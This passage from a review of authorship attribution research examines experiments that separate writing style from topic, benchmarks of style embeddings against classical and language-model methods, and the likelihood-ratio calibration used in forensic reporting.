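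Iakovlev and Littvay therefore coloured the larger map by topic instead, and the silhouette score fell to −0.31. This comparison exaggerates the case for style because they put topics with fewer than ten reports into a single "Other" category, which was unlikely to form a compact group, and calculated the author score from only the eight most prolific authors.

Iakovlev and Littvay's better evidence comes from 36 analysts who each wrote at least six reports on each of two or more topics. Reports by the same analyst on different topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for reports by different analysts on the same topic and 0.70 for reports by different analysts on different topics. They also found each report's closest match, excluding reports by the same analyst on the same topic. The match was by the same analyst in 59% of cases and on the same topic in 16%. Topic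 therefore can't explain most of the similarity between an analyst's reports. Report format and date might explain some of it, because the service revised its templates over the decades and this comparison mixed reports from different periods.

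## Experiments that separate style from topic

Iakovlev and Littvay could not control the analysts' topics, but in an experiment the researcher decides which texts share their content. If two sets of texts have exactly the same content, a method that tells them apart must be using something else, though this could be length or format rather than style.

### Bible translations

Translations of one book are a convenient source of such texts. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa-large to recognise which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. They varied the overlap in content between the two sets of training passages. Their measure of overlap amounts to:

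overlap = H(translation | passage) / H(translation)

H is entropy, as in the clustering scores. The overlap is 0 when each passage appears in only one translation, because its content then identifies the translation, and 1 when every passage appears in both, because content then doesn't help identify it. If each translation supplies 100 passages and the two have 40 in common, the overlap is 0.4.

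The network trained with no overlap was 94.9% accurate on test data with no overlap. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% on test data with full overlap, where guessing would give 50%. The network trained with full overlap scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. So the first network had learned much less about style, even though it scored higher on test data that matched its training data.

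Liu and colleagues also tested how much content remained in the networks' internal vectors by using them to find the same passage in another translation. This worked more than 70% of the time for networks trained with no overlap and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. The vectors lost content gradually during training, and faster when the overlap was higher.

This is good evidence that the link between style and content in the training texts determines what a network learns. The percentages apply to Bible translations, which may be easier or harder to tell apart than two people's emails.

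### The distractor test

The distractor test, which Wegmann and colleagues call STEL-or-Content, checks whether style or content has more influence on an embedding. It builds on the test in *Does It Capture STEL?*, which uses an embedding to match the formal and informal sentences in one pair to those in another. The two sentences in each pair are paraphrases of each other, so their content doesn't show which sentences match.

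The distractor test adds a wrong answer with the right content. In this invented example, the embedding has to match the first message to one of the other two by style:

- **Anchor:** "cant make it tonight, sorry!!"
- **Same style:** "omg this soup is amazing"
- **Distractor:** "I apologise, but I am unable to attend this evening."

The embedding passes if the anchor is closer to the message about soup than to the formal apology, so guessing would succeed half the time. Before any training on authorship, RoBERTa passed 80% of the original items but only 5% of those with a distractor. Its embeddings reflect style, but content nearly always outweighs it. Training on authorship with random negatives raised the score on items with a distractor to 24%, and training with negatives from the same conversation, as was done for CISR, raised it to 42%.

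The score depends on the size of the style change as well as on the embedding, so an embedding can capture a style feature and still score below 50%. The networks trained on same-conversation negatives matched contractions correctly 99% of the time on the original test, but only 4% with a distractor. "It's raining" and "It is raining" are so alike that almost any embedding will put them close together. On formality, which usually changes more of the sentence, the same networks scored 69% with a distractor.

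A high score can also mislead, because a network could get one by placing any two texts with the same content far apart. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their best network did not do this. It did about as well as the others on the original test, and its verification scores were similar whether or not the different-author pairs came from the same conversation.

Some items may also have the wrong answer marked as correct. The test guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than its paraphrase. If the anchor is slightly informal, its formal paraphrase could be closer to it in style than a message full of slang.

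Later versions cover more features. Patel and colleagues added synthetic sentences for their 40 features and found that only embeddings trained to ignore content gave style more weight than content. Rivera Soto and colleagues include distractors in all eleven *STEB* datasets that test this.

### One story in 73 styles

The distractor test uses single sentences, whereas *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) uses short literary texts to compare the effects of topic and style on whole groups of embeddings. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* recounts a brief quarrel on a bus in 99 different styles. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* contains very short items on many subjects, including crime and politics, all in the same dry, ironic style.

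Icard and colleagues took 73 texts from each book, leaving out some of Queneau's versions to keep the two sets equal in number and similar in length. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style, and each of Fénéon's items in one of Queneau's styles. This gave them all four combinations:

| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau rewritten | Queneau's originals |
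| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon rewritten |

They did this in French and again with published English translations, for a total of 584 texts. They embedded the texts with twelve models, most of which were semantic embeddings and none of which was a style embedding such as LUAR or CISR.

They measured how widely each group of 73 texts spreads out by its dispersion, the average distance of the embeddings from the group's centre:

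dispersion = (1/N) × Σ distance(embedding, centre)

The centre is the average of the N embeddings. For example, the centre of the points (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 8) is (3, 4). Each point is 5 away from the centre, so the dispersion is 5.

If topic affects the embeddings, a group with many topics should be more dispersed than a group with one, as long as both have the same variety of styles. The same reasoning applies to style. Icard and colleagues also predicted that topic would matter more than style, so Fénéon's originals, which cover many topics in one style, would be more dispersed than Queneau's. The table shows how many of the twelve models had results that matched each prediction.

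| More dispersed group, if the prediction is right | Less dispersed group | What differs | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fénéon rewritten | Queneau's originals | Topic | 11 | 12 |
| Fénéon's originals | Queneau rewritten | Topic | 12 | 11 |
| Queneau's originals | Queneau rewritten | Style | 8 | 5 |
| Fénéon rewritten | Fénéon's originals | Style | 12 | 12 |
| Fénéon's originals | Queneau's originals | Both, in opposite directions | 9 | 11 |

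The evidence that topic affects these embeddings is strong. Topic had more influence than style in nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. The exceptions fit what is known about how models learn. XLM-RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT, the only two masked language models without further training on meaning, were among the three exceptions in French, and XLM-RoBERTa-large was the only exception in English.

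How far topic outweighs style depends on the texts. Fénéon's subjects vary widely, and news items all about bus accidents would probably have been less dispersed. Queneau's styles, which include a telegram and a sonnet, differ far more than most writers' styles do. Topic could easily outweigh style by more when an investigator compares two ordinary people's emails about different subjects.

The rewritten texts provide weaker evidence for an effect of style. In English, one of the two style predictions failed in seven of the twelve models, significantly in six, and the average over all twelve also contradicted it. The versions of Queneau's story were more dispersed after GPT-4o rewrote them in a single style than in their many original styles.

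Both style comparisons compare human writing with GPT-4o's. In English, the rewritten texts were on average more dispersed than the originals in both cases, even though rewriting added styles to Fénéon's texts and removed them from Queneau's. Rewriting may therefore have spread the embeddings out, which would make the successful style prediction less convincing. The topic predictions are less open to this problem, because such an effect would have helped one and hurt the other, and both were confirmed.

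The prompts also differed in their length limits. For the English versions of Queneau in Fénéon's style, GPT-4o had to use fewer than 30 words and no more than three sentences. The French prompt for the same task and the prompts for rewriting Fénéon had no such limit. A text of under 30 words has room for only a few details of the quarrel on the bus, and if the rewrites kept different details, their embeddings would spread out. The limit could therefore explain part of the reversal in English, but not all of it, because two models also showed a significant reversal in French.

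For Fénéon's items, the prompt included one of Queneau's texts in full as an example of the style to copy, so parts of Queneau's bus story may have ended up in the rewrites along with the style.

Icard and colleagues calculated these dispersions from two-dimensional UMAP maps of the embeddings, averaging the results over 30 maps with different random starting points. Averaging deals with the randomness but not with UMAP's distortion, which makes the size of a group on such maps unreliable. They chose two dimensions because the predictions did best there, and report weaker but similar results with five and ten. Dispersions calculated from the full embeddings would have been better evidence.

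To check whether the four groups were distinct, Icard and colleagues ran k-means with four clusters and scored the results by the average of purity and normalized mutual information (NMI). On the full embeddings, French scores ranged from 0.67 for Mistral's mistral-embed to 0.41 for the small model all-MiniLM-L12-v2, and English scores ranged from 0.75 for voyage-2 to 0.43 for a multilingual version of MPNet. After a reduction to two dimensions, mistral-embed reached 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English. These individual scores are a better guide than the paper's averages, which don't match them. For example, the twelve scores for the full French embeddings average 0.58, but the paper gives 0.66.

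The higher scores show that some models can separate the groups, including the two that tell the same bus story. The scores don't prove that style is the reason, because those two groups also differ in who wrote them and, in English, in the limit on length.

Icard and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences in dispersion between Queneau's originals and the rewritten versions. The largest correlation was 0.36, for measures of complexity and readability in French, which account for about 13% of the variation. The correlations for function words were −0.28 in French and −0.25 in English, and those for punctuation were −0.12 and −0.10.

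Icard and colleagues mark all of these as highly significant, along with a correlation of only 0.05 in another comparison. A correlation that small can't reach significance with 73 texts in each group. They seem to have compared every text in one group with every text in the other, which gives 5,329 differences from only 146 independent texts. With 146 texts, a correlation needs to be about 0.21 to be significant at the same level. The results for function words and for complexity in French would still be significant, but those for punctuation would not.

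### Interleaved books

Novels pose a different problem, because neighbouring passages tend to share a scene. If a program sorts a mix of passages from two novels into two groups, the groups may partly match the novels just because both come in long runs of neighbouring passages. Yoffe, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification*.

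They split one text into segments, inserted these at random places in another, and cut the result into passages of equal length, from 10 to 2,000 words. K-means then sorted the passages into two clusters. To find out whether the clusters matched the two texts better than runs alone would explain, they took these steps:

1. Write the clusters as a sequence of 0s and 1s in reading order.
2. For each distance between passages, calculate how strongly the labels at that distance tend to agree.
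3. Use these values to fill a table with the expected link between every pair of passages, which depends only on how far apart they are.
4. Draw one random number per passage from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many linked quantities, with the links in the table. Turn numbers above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0.
5. Repeat step 4 to get 1,000 random sequences, and measure how well each one matches the true division between the texts.
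6. Count how many random sequences match it at least as well as the real clusters do. If fewer than 5% do, runs alone are an unlikely explanation.

The calculation in step 2 is called autocovariance:

A(d) = (1/m) × Σ (label of passage j − average label) × (label of passage j + d − average label)

Here m is the number of passages and d is the distance. For the sequence 1 1 1 0 0 0, the average label is 0.5. Four of the five neighbouring pairs agree and contribute 0.25 each, and the other contributes −0.25, so A(1) is 0.75/6, or 0.125. For 1 0 1 0 1 0, A(1) is −0.21. The random sequences for the first example would therefore tend to contain runs, and those for the second would tend to alternate.

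Yoffe and colleagues applied the test to 50 pairings labelled as different authors and 55 pairs of books by the same author. A significant match counts as a true positive for different authors and a false positive for the same author. They tested each pair under many settings, varying the passage length and, for the counts, the n-gram length. The table shows the share of pairs with a significant match in at least one setting, and the share of all results that were significant.

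| Representation, clustered with k-means | Pairs: true positives | Pairs: false positives | All settings: true positives | All settings: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams with TF-IDF | 100% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 7.9% |
| Character n-grams as z-scores | 100% | 29.1% | 61.7% | 11.3% |
| STAR | 100% | 38.2% | 100% | 34.2% |

Word n-grams converted to z-scores did much worse. In at least one setting, they failed to group any same-author pair together, probably because runs of three or four words are too rare in short passages to give stable counts.

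Yoffe and colleagues conclude that neural and supervised methods are more likely to mistake theme for style, though they also call STAR's false positive rate low in their discussion. STAR has 21 same-author pairs and word n-grams have 16. Without the seven pairs that clearly differ in genre, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Silmarillion*, the rates are 29.2% and 25.5%, so most of the gap comes from genre.

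The gap is much wider across all settings, but in that comparison the word n-grams also missed more than half of the real differences between authors. Many of their settings were unpromising, such as four-word sequences in very short passages. The wider gap may partly reflect this low sensitivity, since a method that rarely finds any difference will also rarely find a false one.

The preparation of the texts put STAR at a further disadvantage. Yoffe and colleagues removed capital letters and punctuation from all the texts so that their method would suit old manuscripts, but a network trained on ordinary text may rely on those clues to style. They removed most names for the n-grams but don't report doing so for STAR. If the names stayed in, STAR could separate *David Copperfield* from *Oliver Twist* by their characters. The results therefore can't show that theme generally causes more errors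 with neural embeddings than with word counts. But STAR may also have had an advantage, since its training data included books from Project Gutenberg, which has both Dickens and Austen.

The evidence against supervised methods is also limited. Yoffe and colleagues tested a version of the General Imposters method on n-grams. With word n-grams, it separated all 55 same-author pairs in at least one setting. But this version had no decoy authors. It was trained on labelled passages from the two books to identify which book a passage came from, which is a different task from deciding whether the same author wrote both. Two novels by Dickens, for example, differ in many ways that such a program can learn.

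The choice of books also affects the rates. Of the 55 same-author pairs, 21 consist of two *Harry Potter* novels, which share a genre, a setting and most of their characters. One of the 50 "different-author" pairings matches C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters* with his own Narnia books, so a method is scored as correct for separating them, even though separating two books by the same author counts as an error in the same-author pairs.

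The test also can't detect a theme or narrative form that lasts for a whole book. When k-means clustered 1,000-word passages by their word pairs, it separated *David Copperfield* from *Oliver Twist* almost perfectly, and the test showed that runs of similar neighbouring passages could not explain the separation. The most useful features were first-person and third-person phrases, because David Copperfield tells his own story and Oliver Twist doesn't. A significant result therefore rules out runs but leaves other explanations, including genre, point of view and the author's style.

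### Topic leakage in verification datasets

In most studies, researchers can't rewrite or interleave the texts, so they test methods on topics that were not in the training data. This works only if the test topics really differ from the training topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) uses "topic leakage" more narrowly than usual, to mean test topics that resemble training topics despite having different labels. For example, the training data might include restaurants and the test data cooking.

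The fan fiction from the PAN competitions of 2020 and 2021 comes from about 4,000 fictional worlds, and researchers had treated each world as a separate topic. But a random split can put closely related worlds on opposite sides of the training and test data, such as *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie*, or *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. Many of the words that a program learns to rely on in one world will also appear in the other.

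Their remedy is to choose topics that are as different as possible. They average the semantic embeddings of all the stories in each fictional world and start with the world that is least like the others. They then keep adding the world with the lowest leakage score:

leakage score = average similarity to the chosen worlds × highest similarity to any of them

The formula includes the highest similarity because a world that closely resembles just one of the chosen worlds could still have a low average similarity. Sawatphol and colleagues stopped at 70 worlds for their main comparison and also drew five random sets of 70.

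To measure the effect, they built a program that ignores the most frequent words and compares texts by the rest, which are mostly content words. Its overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 on the random sets to 0.852 on the more varied one. Scores for character n-grams (0.927 against 0.926) and LUAR (0.889 against 0.887) hardly changed. The ranking of methods also became somewhat more consistent across test splits, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.86.

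These effects are small, and the content-word program still had an AUROC of 0.95 on the more varied set. One reason may be that the remedy separates training topics from test topics, while this program mainly compares the two texts in a pair. If both texts by one author are about sword fights, their shared words will help even if no training text mentions a sword. Some of the remaining words may also reflect style, such as "whilst", which is too rare to be among the most frequent words.

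Newer studies also find that scores fall on unfamiliar material. *GerAV* (2026) tests fine-tuned language models on German texts and reports an average F1 score 0.06 higher when training and test texts come from the same domain. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) represents each author as a mixture of styles, and its results worsen on Reddit forums absent from the training data, even with StyleDistance embeddings.

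Such a fall is not proof that a method relied on topic, because a person's style also changes with the setting.

A more direct check is to give a method only the topic and see how often it still finds the author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 34 recent research papers on language technology. The model named one of a paper's authors in 12% of cases when it was given five keywords and asked who works on the subject. It did so in 53% of cases when given the title and abstract, and in 76% when given the full main text and asked who wrote it.

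Knowing who works on a subject is therefore enough to identify an author of about half of these papers. The improvement with the full text may come partly from style, but a full paper also contains much more detail about the research and often cites its authors' earlier work.

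## Which method attributes authors better

Off-the-shelf style embeddings usually do better than generic counts of words and characters. But a classical method trained on the candidate authors' own writing often matches or beats a neural network. The results depend heavily on how long the texts are and whether their topics reveal the author.

### Forty representations on one benchmark

*STEB*, from June 2026, is the widest comparison so far. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 representations on 96 datasets in seven languages, without adapting any of them to a particular dataset. The five tasks are authorship retrieval, clustering, style matching (with and without a distractor), pair classification and probing. Pair classification checks whether two texts with the same label, such as the same author, have a higher cosine similarity than two with different labels. Probing tests whether a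 simple classifier can predict features such as the number of adjectives from a text's vector.

The table shows English results for ten representations. Verification means classifying pairs of texts by whether they have the same author, and nearly all the pairs come from the PAN competitions.

| Representation | Kind | Retrieval (mean reciprocal rank) | Verification (AUROC) | Clustering (V-measure) | Distractor test (accuracy) |
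|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Style embedding | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 19.8% |
| STAR | Style embedding | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.259 | 23.9% |
| StyleDistance | Style embedding | 0.496 | 0.662 | 0.185 | 44.0% |
| CISR | Style embedding | 0.459 | 0.664 | 0.153 | 33.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Masked language model | 0.632 | 0.705 | 0.214 | 24.2% |
| E5-large-v2 | Semantic embedding | 0.499 | 0.647 | 0.111 | 15.8% |
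| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Semantic embedding | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.027 | 23.1% |
| TF-IDF n-grams | Classical | 0.510 | 0.645 | 0.068 | 13.7% |
| Function words | Classical | 0.431 | 0.609 | 0.072 | 14.5% |
| Stylometric features | Classical | 0.395 | 0.605 | 0.097 | 25.9% |

The TF-IDF n-grams combine sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. The stylometric features are counts of parts of speech and of surface elements such as syllables and punctuation marks.

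LUAR-CRUD has the best retrieval score by a wide margin, but the four retrieval datasets don't control for topic. E5-large-v2 reaches 0.50 on them, although it was trained to represent meaning. The TF-IDF n-grams do slightly better than StyleDistance and CISR, probably because they pick up topical words that StyleDistance and CISR were trained to ignore. The choice of tests may also favour LUAR a little, because Rivera Soto led the work on both *STEB* and LUAR, and the Amazon reviews in *STEB* come from LUAR's original tests.

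The clustering scores are weak evidence about attribution. Of the 53 clustering datasets, 29 concern text from language models, and most of the others have labels such as genre, dialect, age or politeness. Only one dataset has labels for individual authors, James Joyce and Shakespeare. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading model on the standard benchmark for semantic embeddings, is also an outlier. It scores 0.03, while the other semantic embeddings score between 0.07 and 0.11, about the same as the classical features.

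On the distractor test, stylometric features beat both LUAR-CRUD and STAR. But a representation can apparently do fairly well on this test because it reflects content only weakly, even if it captures little style. GPT-2 XL scores 26.3%, yet its AUROC for verification is 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The result also doesn't extend to classical features in general, since function words and TF-IDF n-grams score about 14%.

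Probing is also hard to interpret, because the classifier probably misses information that the vectors contain. It got only 53% right even with the stylometric features, which come from the same software toolkit that supplied the correct answers.

Rivera Soto and colleagues combine the tasks into two overall scores out of 100, and different methods lead on each. On the first, which is based on the tasks researchers have used most often, LUAR-CRUD, STAR and LUAR-MUD lead with about 51 each. On the second, which gives a third of the weight to the distractor test, StyleDistance leads with 56, and LUAR-CRUD scores 43.6, just below the stylometric features at 44.5.

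The average score over 29 datasets of individual authors, which combines verification and retrieval, is a better guide to attribution. LUAR-CRUD scores 77 and STAR 72. DeBERTa-v3-large, with no training on authorship, scores 68. StyleDistance scores 60, TF-IDF n-grams and CISR 59 each, function words 53 and stylometric features 51. The best style embeddings are therefore well ahead of generic classical features, but StyleDistance and CISR, the embeddings most strongly designed to ignore content, score about the same as TF-IDF n-grams.

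### When topic stops helping

LUAR-CRUD and STAR lose much of their lead when topic no longer helps distinguish authors. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured this with PAN tasks in which a program must find where the author changes within a document. The tasks use pairs of neighbouring paragraphs or sentences and have three levels of difficulty.

| AUROC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.583 |
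| LUAR-CRUD | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 |
| StyleDistance | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.622 |
| CISR | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (semantic) | 0.874 | 0.663 | 0.443 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | 0.770 | 0.607 | 0.510 |
| Function words | 0.684 | 0.583 | 0.523 |
| Stylometric features | 0.773 | 0.507 | 0.466 |

The semantic embedding scores almost as high as STAR on the easy pairs, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method recognises style. On the hard pairs, the semantic embedding falls below 0.5, so passages by different people tended to be closer in meaning than passages by the same person. CISR scores highest on the hard pairs, though STAR was nine points ahead of it on the easy pairs.

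The paper's main text describes the hard pairs as sharing no content, while its appendix describes topics as overlapping more at each level. Under either description, a change of topic would not reveal a change of author, so the ranking supports the same conclusion.

None of the classical features does much better than guessing on the hard pairs. But these passages are very short, and a count of function words in one paragraph is mostly noise. The test doesn't measure how the same features would do on long texts about a single topic. On whole books, Yoffe and colleagues found that STAR wrongly separated more same-author pairs than word n-grams did, though mainly because of genre.

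### Languages other than English

*STEB* also covers verification in Dutch, Greek and Spanish, and retrieval in French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Two multilingual style embeddings, MSR and mStyleDistance, did worse than several models trained mainly on English.

| Representation | Verification (AUROC) | Retrieval (mean reciprocal rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.740 | 0.478 |
| StyleDistance | 0.724 | 0.445 |
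| CISR | 0.701 | 0.379 |
| STAR | 0.713 | 0.358 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.724 | 0.301 |
| MSR | 0.694 | 0.284 |
| mStyleDistance | 0.599 | 0.147 |
| TF-IDF n-grams, fitted to Reddit | 0.630 | 0.385 |
| Function words | 0.543 | 0.152 |

LUAR-CRUD drops from first place in English retrieval to well behind DeBERTa and StyleDistance. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that StyleDistance and CISR both learned to separate style from content, and suggest that this may help a model work in other languages. The results could also arise because a network that has learned little Polish can still detect punctuation and capital letters.

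The TF-IDF n-grams did better at retrieval than every style embedding except StyleDistance, although their weights came from Reddit posts. However, a version fitted to general web pages scored only 0.320, and the comparison covers only four datasets. The function-word list did badly because its words are English, so its score doesn't measure how well Greek function words would work on Greek texts.

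### Asking a language model who wrote a text

An investigator could also ask a language model to match texts by author, but Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the embedding model LUAR-CRUD was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They tested both on 100 sets of sentences from Amazon reviews, each of which had one match among 100 other sets. LUAR-CRUD ranked the right match first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, and ranked it in the top eight 95% of the time, compared with 69%.

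The comparison was not quite even. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to disregard topic, while LUAR-CRUD could use it, which could help because the same person often reviews similar products. GPT-5.2 also had to rank all 100 candidates in one answer. In the 41 searches where its first choice was wrong, it ranked the right match second to eighth only ten times, so the lower part of its ranking contained little information. It might have done better with a shorter list of candidates.

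OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from this result whether embeddings still beat prompting. Their cost advantage is more likely to last. Running 100 searches with GPT-5.2 cost $22. Rivera Soto and colleagues estimate that a single search of a Reddit collection with 120,000 authors would require a prompt of 5.1 million tokens, far more than the 400,000 that GPT-5.2 accepts. An embedding model has to process each text only once, and comparing the stored embedding with a new query then takes very little computing.

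*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, October 2026) also favours embeddings, but its evidence is much weaker. The study used 30 posts by ten bloggers and gave each method one known post per blogger. It tested three fairly small open models: Mixtral-8x7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the best result for each approach.

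| What the method compares with the disputed post | Correct out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A known post by each blogger, in a prompt | 13 | 43% |
| A language model's description of each blogger's style, in a prompt | 10 | 33% |
| LISA embeddings, all 768 dimensions | 11 | 37% |
| LISA embeddings, in two stages | 17 | 57% |

The two-stage version first keeps the two bloggers whose posts are most similar to the disputed one. It then compares these two again using only selected dimensions of the embedding. The first stage kept the right blogger in 17 of the 30 cases, and the second stage chose correctly in all 17.

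The second stage's perfect result is suspect because Habib and colleagues tried several settings and apparently chose the best one on the same 30 posts. The other two-stage settings got between 9 and 15 right. Without the second stage, LISA got two fewer posts right than prompting, a difference that could easily be chance.

When the models were given only a list of anonymous author labels, their accuracy was near chance, because a label contains no information about how someone writes.

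The choice of language model probably matters more than the choice between prompts and embeddings. Habib and colleagues mention an earlier study by Huang, Chen and Shu in which GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 of 84% when given writing samples and advice on which linguistic features to examine, while a small open model from Mistral reached 11%.

*GerAV* reports a larger test in German, comparing GPT-5 with Gemma-3, a much smaller open model with 12 billion parameters, on 480 pairs of social media texts. After fine-tuning on 80,000 pairs, Gemma-3 scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5 on F1 but only 0.03 higher on accuracy. This suggests that GPT-5 too often judged two texts by the same person to be by different people. GPT-5 did worse when told to analyse the style of both texts before answering.

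### Classical methods trained for the task

*STEB* is a hard test for classical methods because it doesn't fit the features to the case, as a researcher normally would. Burrows's Delta, for instance, owes much of its accuracy to standardising word rates across the candidates' texts. *STEB*'s function-word vectors are plain counts, and its n-gram weights come from general web text. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring stylometric features to each task would probably raise the scores.

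Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022) trained both kinds of method on the same data in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*. Their classical system fed character n-grams, part-of-speech n-grams and some summary statistics into logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each feature. They compared it with BERT, a masked language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned to name the author. They calculated accuracy for each author and averaged the results, so that prolific authors didn't dominate the scores.

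| Texts | Words per author, roughly | N-grams | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN fan fiction | 6,000 | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| Student texts | 22,000 | 86.5% | 60.3% |
| *Guardian* articles | 36,000 | 100% | 84.2% |
| News articles (CCAT50) | 50,000 | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Blog posts | 160,000 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Film reviews | 350,000 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 400,000 | 57.7% | 59.1% |

Tyo and colleagues conclude that n-grams are the better choice below about 50,000 words per author and BERT above about 100,000. N-grams lead by 11 to 26 points when there is little text per author, but BERT's lead never reaches three points, even when there is a lot.

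N-grams were also more accurate than BERT when the topic or genre changed. On the texts by 21 students that Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues collected, n-grams were 83% accurate on new topics and 84% on new genres, compared with 49% and 45% for BERT. On the *Guardian* articles, the gap was about 11 or 12 points. Both collections are small, and BERT does badly on small collections, so their size may explain part of the gap.

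In verification, the ranking seemed to reverse. BERT had an AUROC of 0.89 on Amazon reviews, 0.92 on blogs and 0.96 on books, compared with 0.77, 0.54 and 0.87 for n-grams. But both scored 0.97 on the PAN 2021 fan fiction, the only one of the four tests whose authors were all missing from the training data. In the other three, the network could have learned to recognise particular people, which would help it in the test but not in a case about someone it had not trained on. Text length may also have mattered, since the average Amazon review has only 63 words.

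A good verification score also doesn't guarantee good attribution. Tyo and colleagues trained BERT for verification on the blogs in two ways, and the AUROC was almost the same (0.923 and 0.928). But when they used the two networks to choose among 50 bloggers, the first was 67% accurate and the second, which had trained on the hardest negatives in each batch, was 72% accurate. Choosing among 50 people means distinguishing the right author from the most similar wrong one, which is much harder than judging most pairs in a verification test.

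BERT is now old, and *GerAV* is a more recent test on short texts, with German tweets averaging 34 words and single Reddit posts averaging about 70. The style embedding MSR beat the trained classical method, with an average F1 of 0.74, although its training on authorship included no German. The classical method, an n-gram classifier trained on German pairs from the same sources, scored at most 0.69. A neural network that had won the 2020 and 2021 PAN verification competitions on long fan fiction scored 0.64. The best fine-tuned language model reached 0.83.

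The fine-tuned model's advantage shrank as the texts got longer. It did best on texts of up to about 100 words, but at around 1,000 words the other methods did almost as well. It also needed many training examples. When the training set was cut from 80,000 pairs to 10,000, F1 on the mixed test texts fell from 0.83 to 0.79, and with 2,500 pairs it fell to 0.52.

### The *Federalist Papers* again

General-purpose embeddings did worse than function words at attributing the *Federalist* essays, a classic problem in the field. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, compared embeddings from BERT, GPT and Llama with much smaller statistical models. They tested each method by leaving out one essay of known authorship at a time and predicting its author from the rest.

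The most accurate method began with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts and describes each text as a mixture of these groups. Researchers usually call the groups topics, because words such as "army", "fleet" and "treaty" end up together. Jeong and Rockova gave LDA only function words, so its groups reflect habits of grammar more than subject matter. A classifier made of many small decision trees then estimated the probability that Madison wrote each essay.

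With this method, the estimates for Hamilton's and Madison's known essays didn't overlap, and all 12 disputed essays fell on Madison's side. With GPT embeddings, the two ranges overlapped substantially. The estimates for Nos. 49, 51 and 63 still favoured Madison, but they fell where the embeddings can't distinguish the two authors. Fine-tuning the embeddings didn't consistently help.

The small number of essays probably explains much of this, since only 14 are undisputedly Madison's. With thousands of numbers per text, a classifier can separate so few examples by chance in far more ways than it can with a handful of word groups. The result is good evidence against using general-purpose embeddings on a small set of long texts, but not against style embeddings such as LUAR, because Jeong and Rockova didn't focus on models trained to recognise authors.

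They also asked ChatGPT who wrote No. 52 and got contradictory answers. Unlike their classifier's estimate, these answers come with no reliable measure of uncertainty.

### The likelihood ratio and its cost

A court needs to know how strong the evidence is, which rankings and cosine similarities don't measure. Many forensic scientists recommend that experts report a likelihood ratio, as Mosteller and Wallace calculated for Hamilton and Madison. For two texts, this is the probability of the evidence if one person wrote both, divided by its probability if different people did. The ratio therefore depends on how similar the texts are and how common such a similarity is among other writers. Suppose a threatening letter and a suspect's emails share an odd use of commas. If the chance of this is 30% when one person wrote everything and 1% when different people did, the likelihood ratio is 30. If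 half the population used commas that way, the same resemblance would be almost no evidence that the suspect wrote the letter.

The judge or jury is responsible for combining this likelihood ratio with the other evidence. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that an expert who states who wrote a text oversteps their role, because that conclusion depends on evidence the expert hasn't examined.

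Most methods produce a score that isn't yet a likelihood ratio. Researchers convert it by calibration, usually with logistic regression:

log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

They choose α and β using pairs of texts whose authorship they know. The next step is to check whether the resulting ratios deserve belief, and the usual measure for this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

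LR is the likelihood ratio for each pair. A perfect system would have a cost of 0. A system that always gives an LR of 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, has a cost of 1. If a system's cost is above 1, its ratios mislead more than they help.

In this invented example, two same-author pairs have ratios of 20 and 0.5, and two different-author pairs have ratios of 0.1 and 0.02. The cost is 0.46, mostly because the 0.5 slightly favours different authors. Dividing all four ratios by 100 keeps the pairs in the same order, so AUROC stays at 1, but the cost rises to 2.56. In court, the new ratios would wrongly support different authors for both same-author pairs, once by 200 to 1, and AUROC can't detect this error.

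### Combining classical features with embeddings

Ghatpande and colleagues used this measure to test classical features, embeddings and combinations of the two on Japanese blogs. They took two posts by each of 2,287 bloggers and cut every post to about 1,000 characters. Different groups of bloggers supplied the texts for training, calibration and testing.

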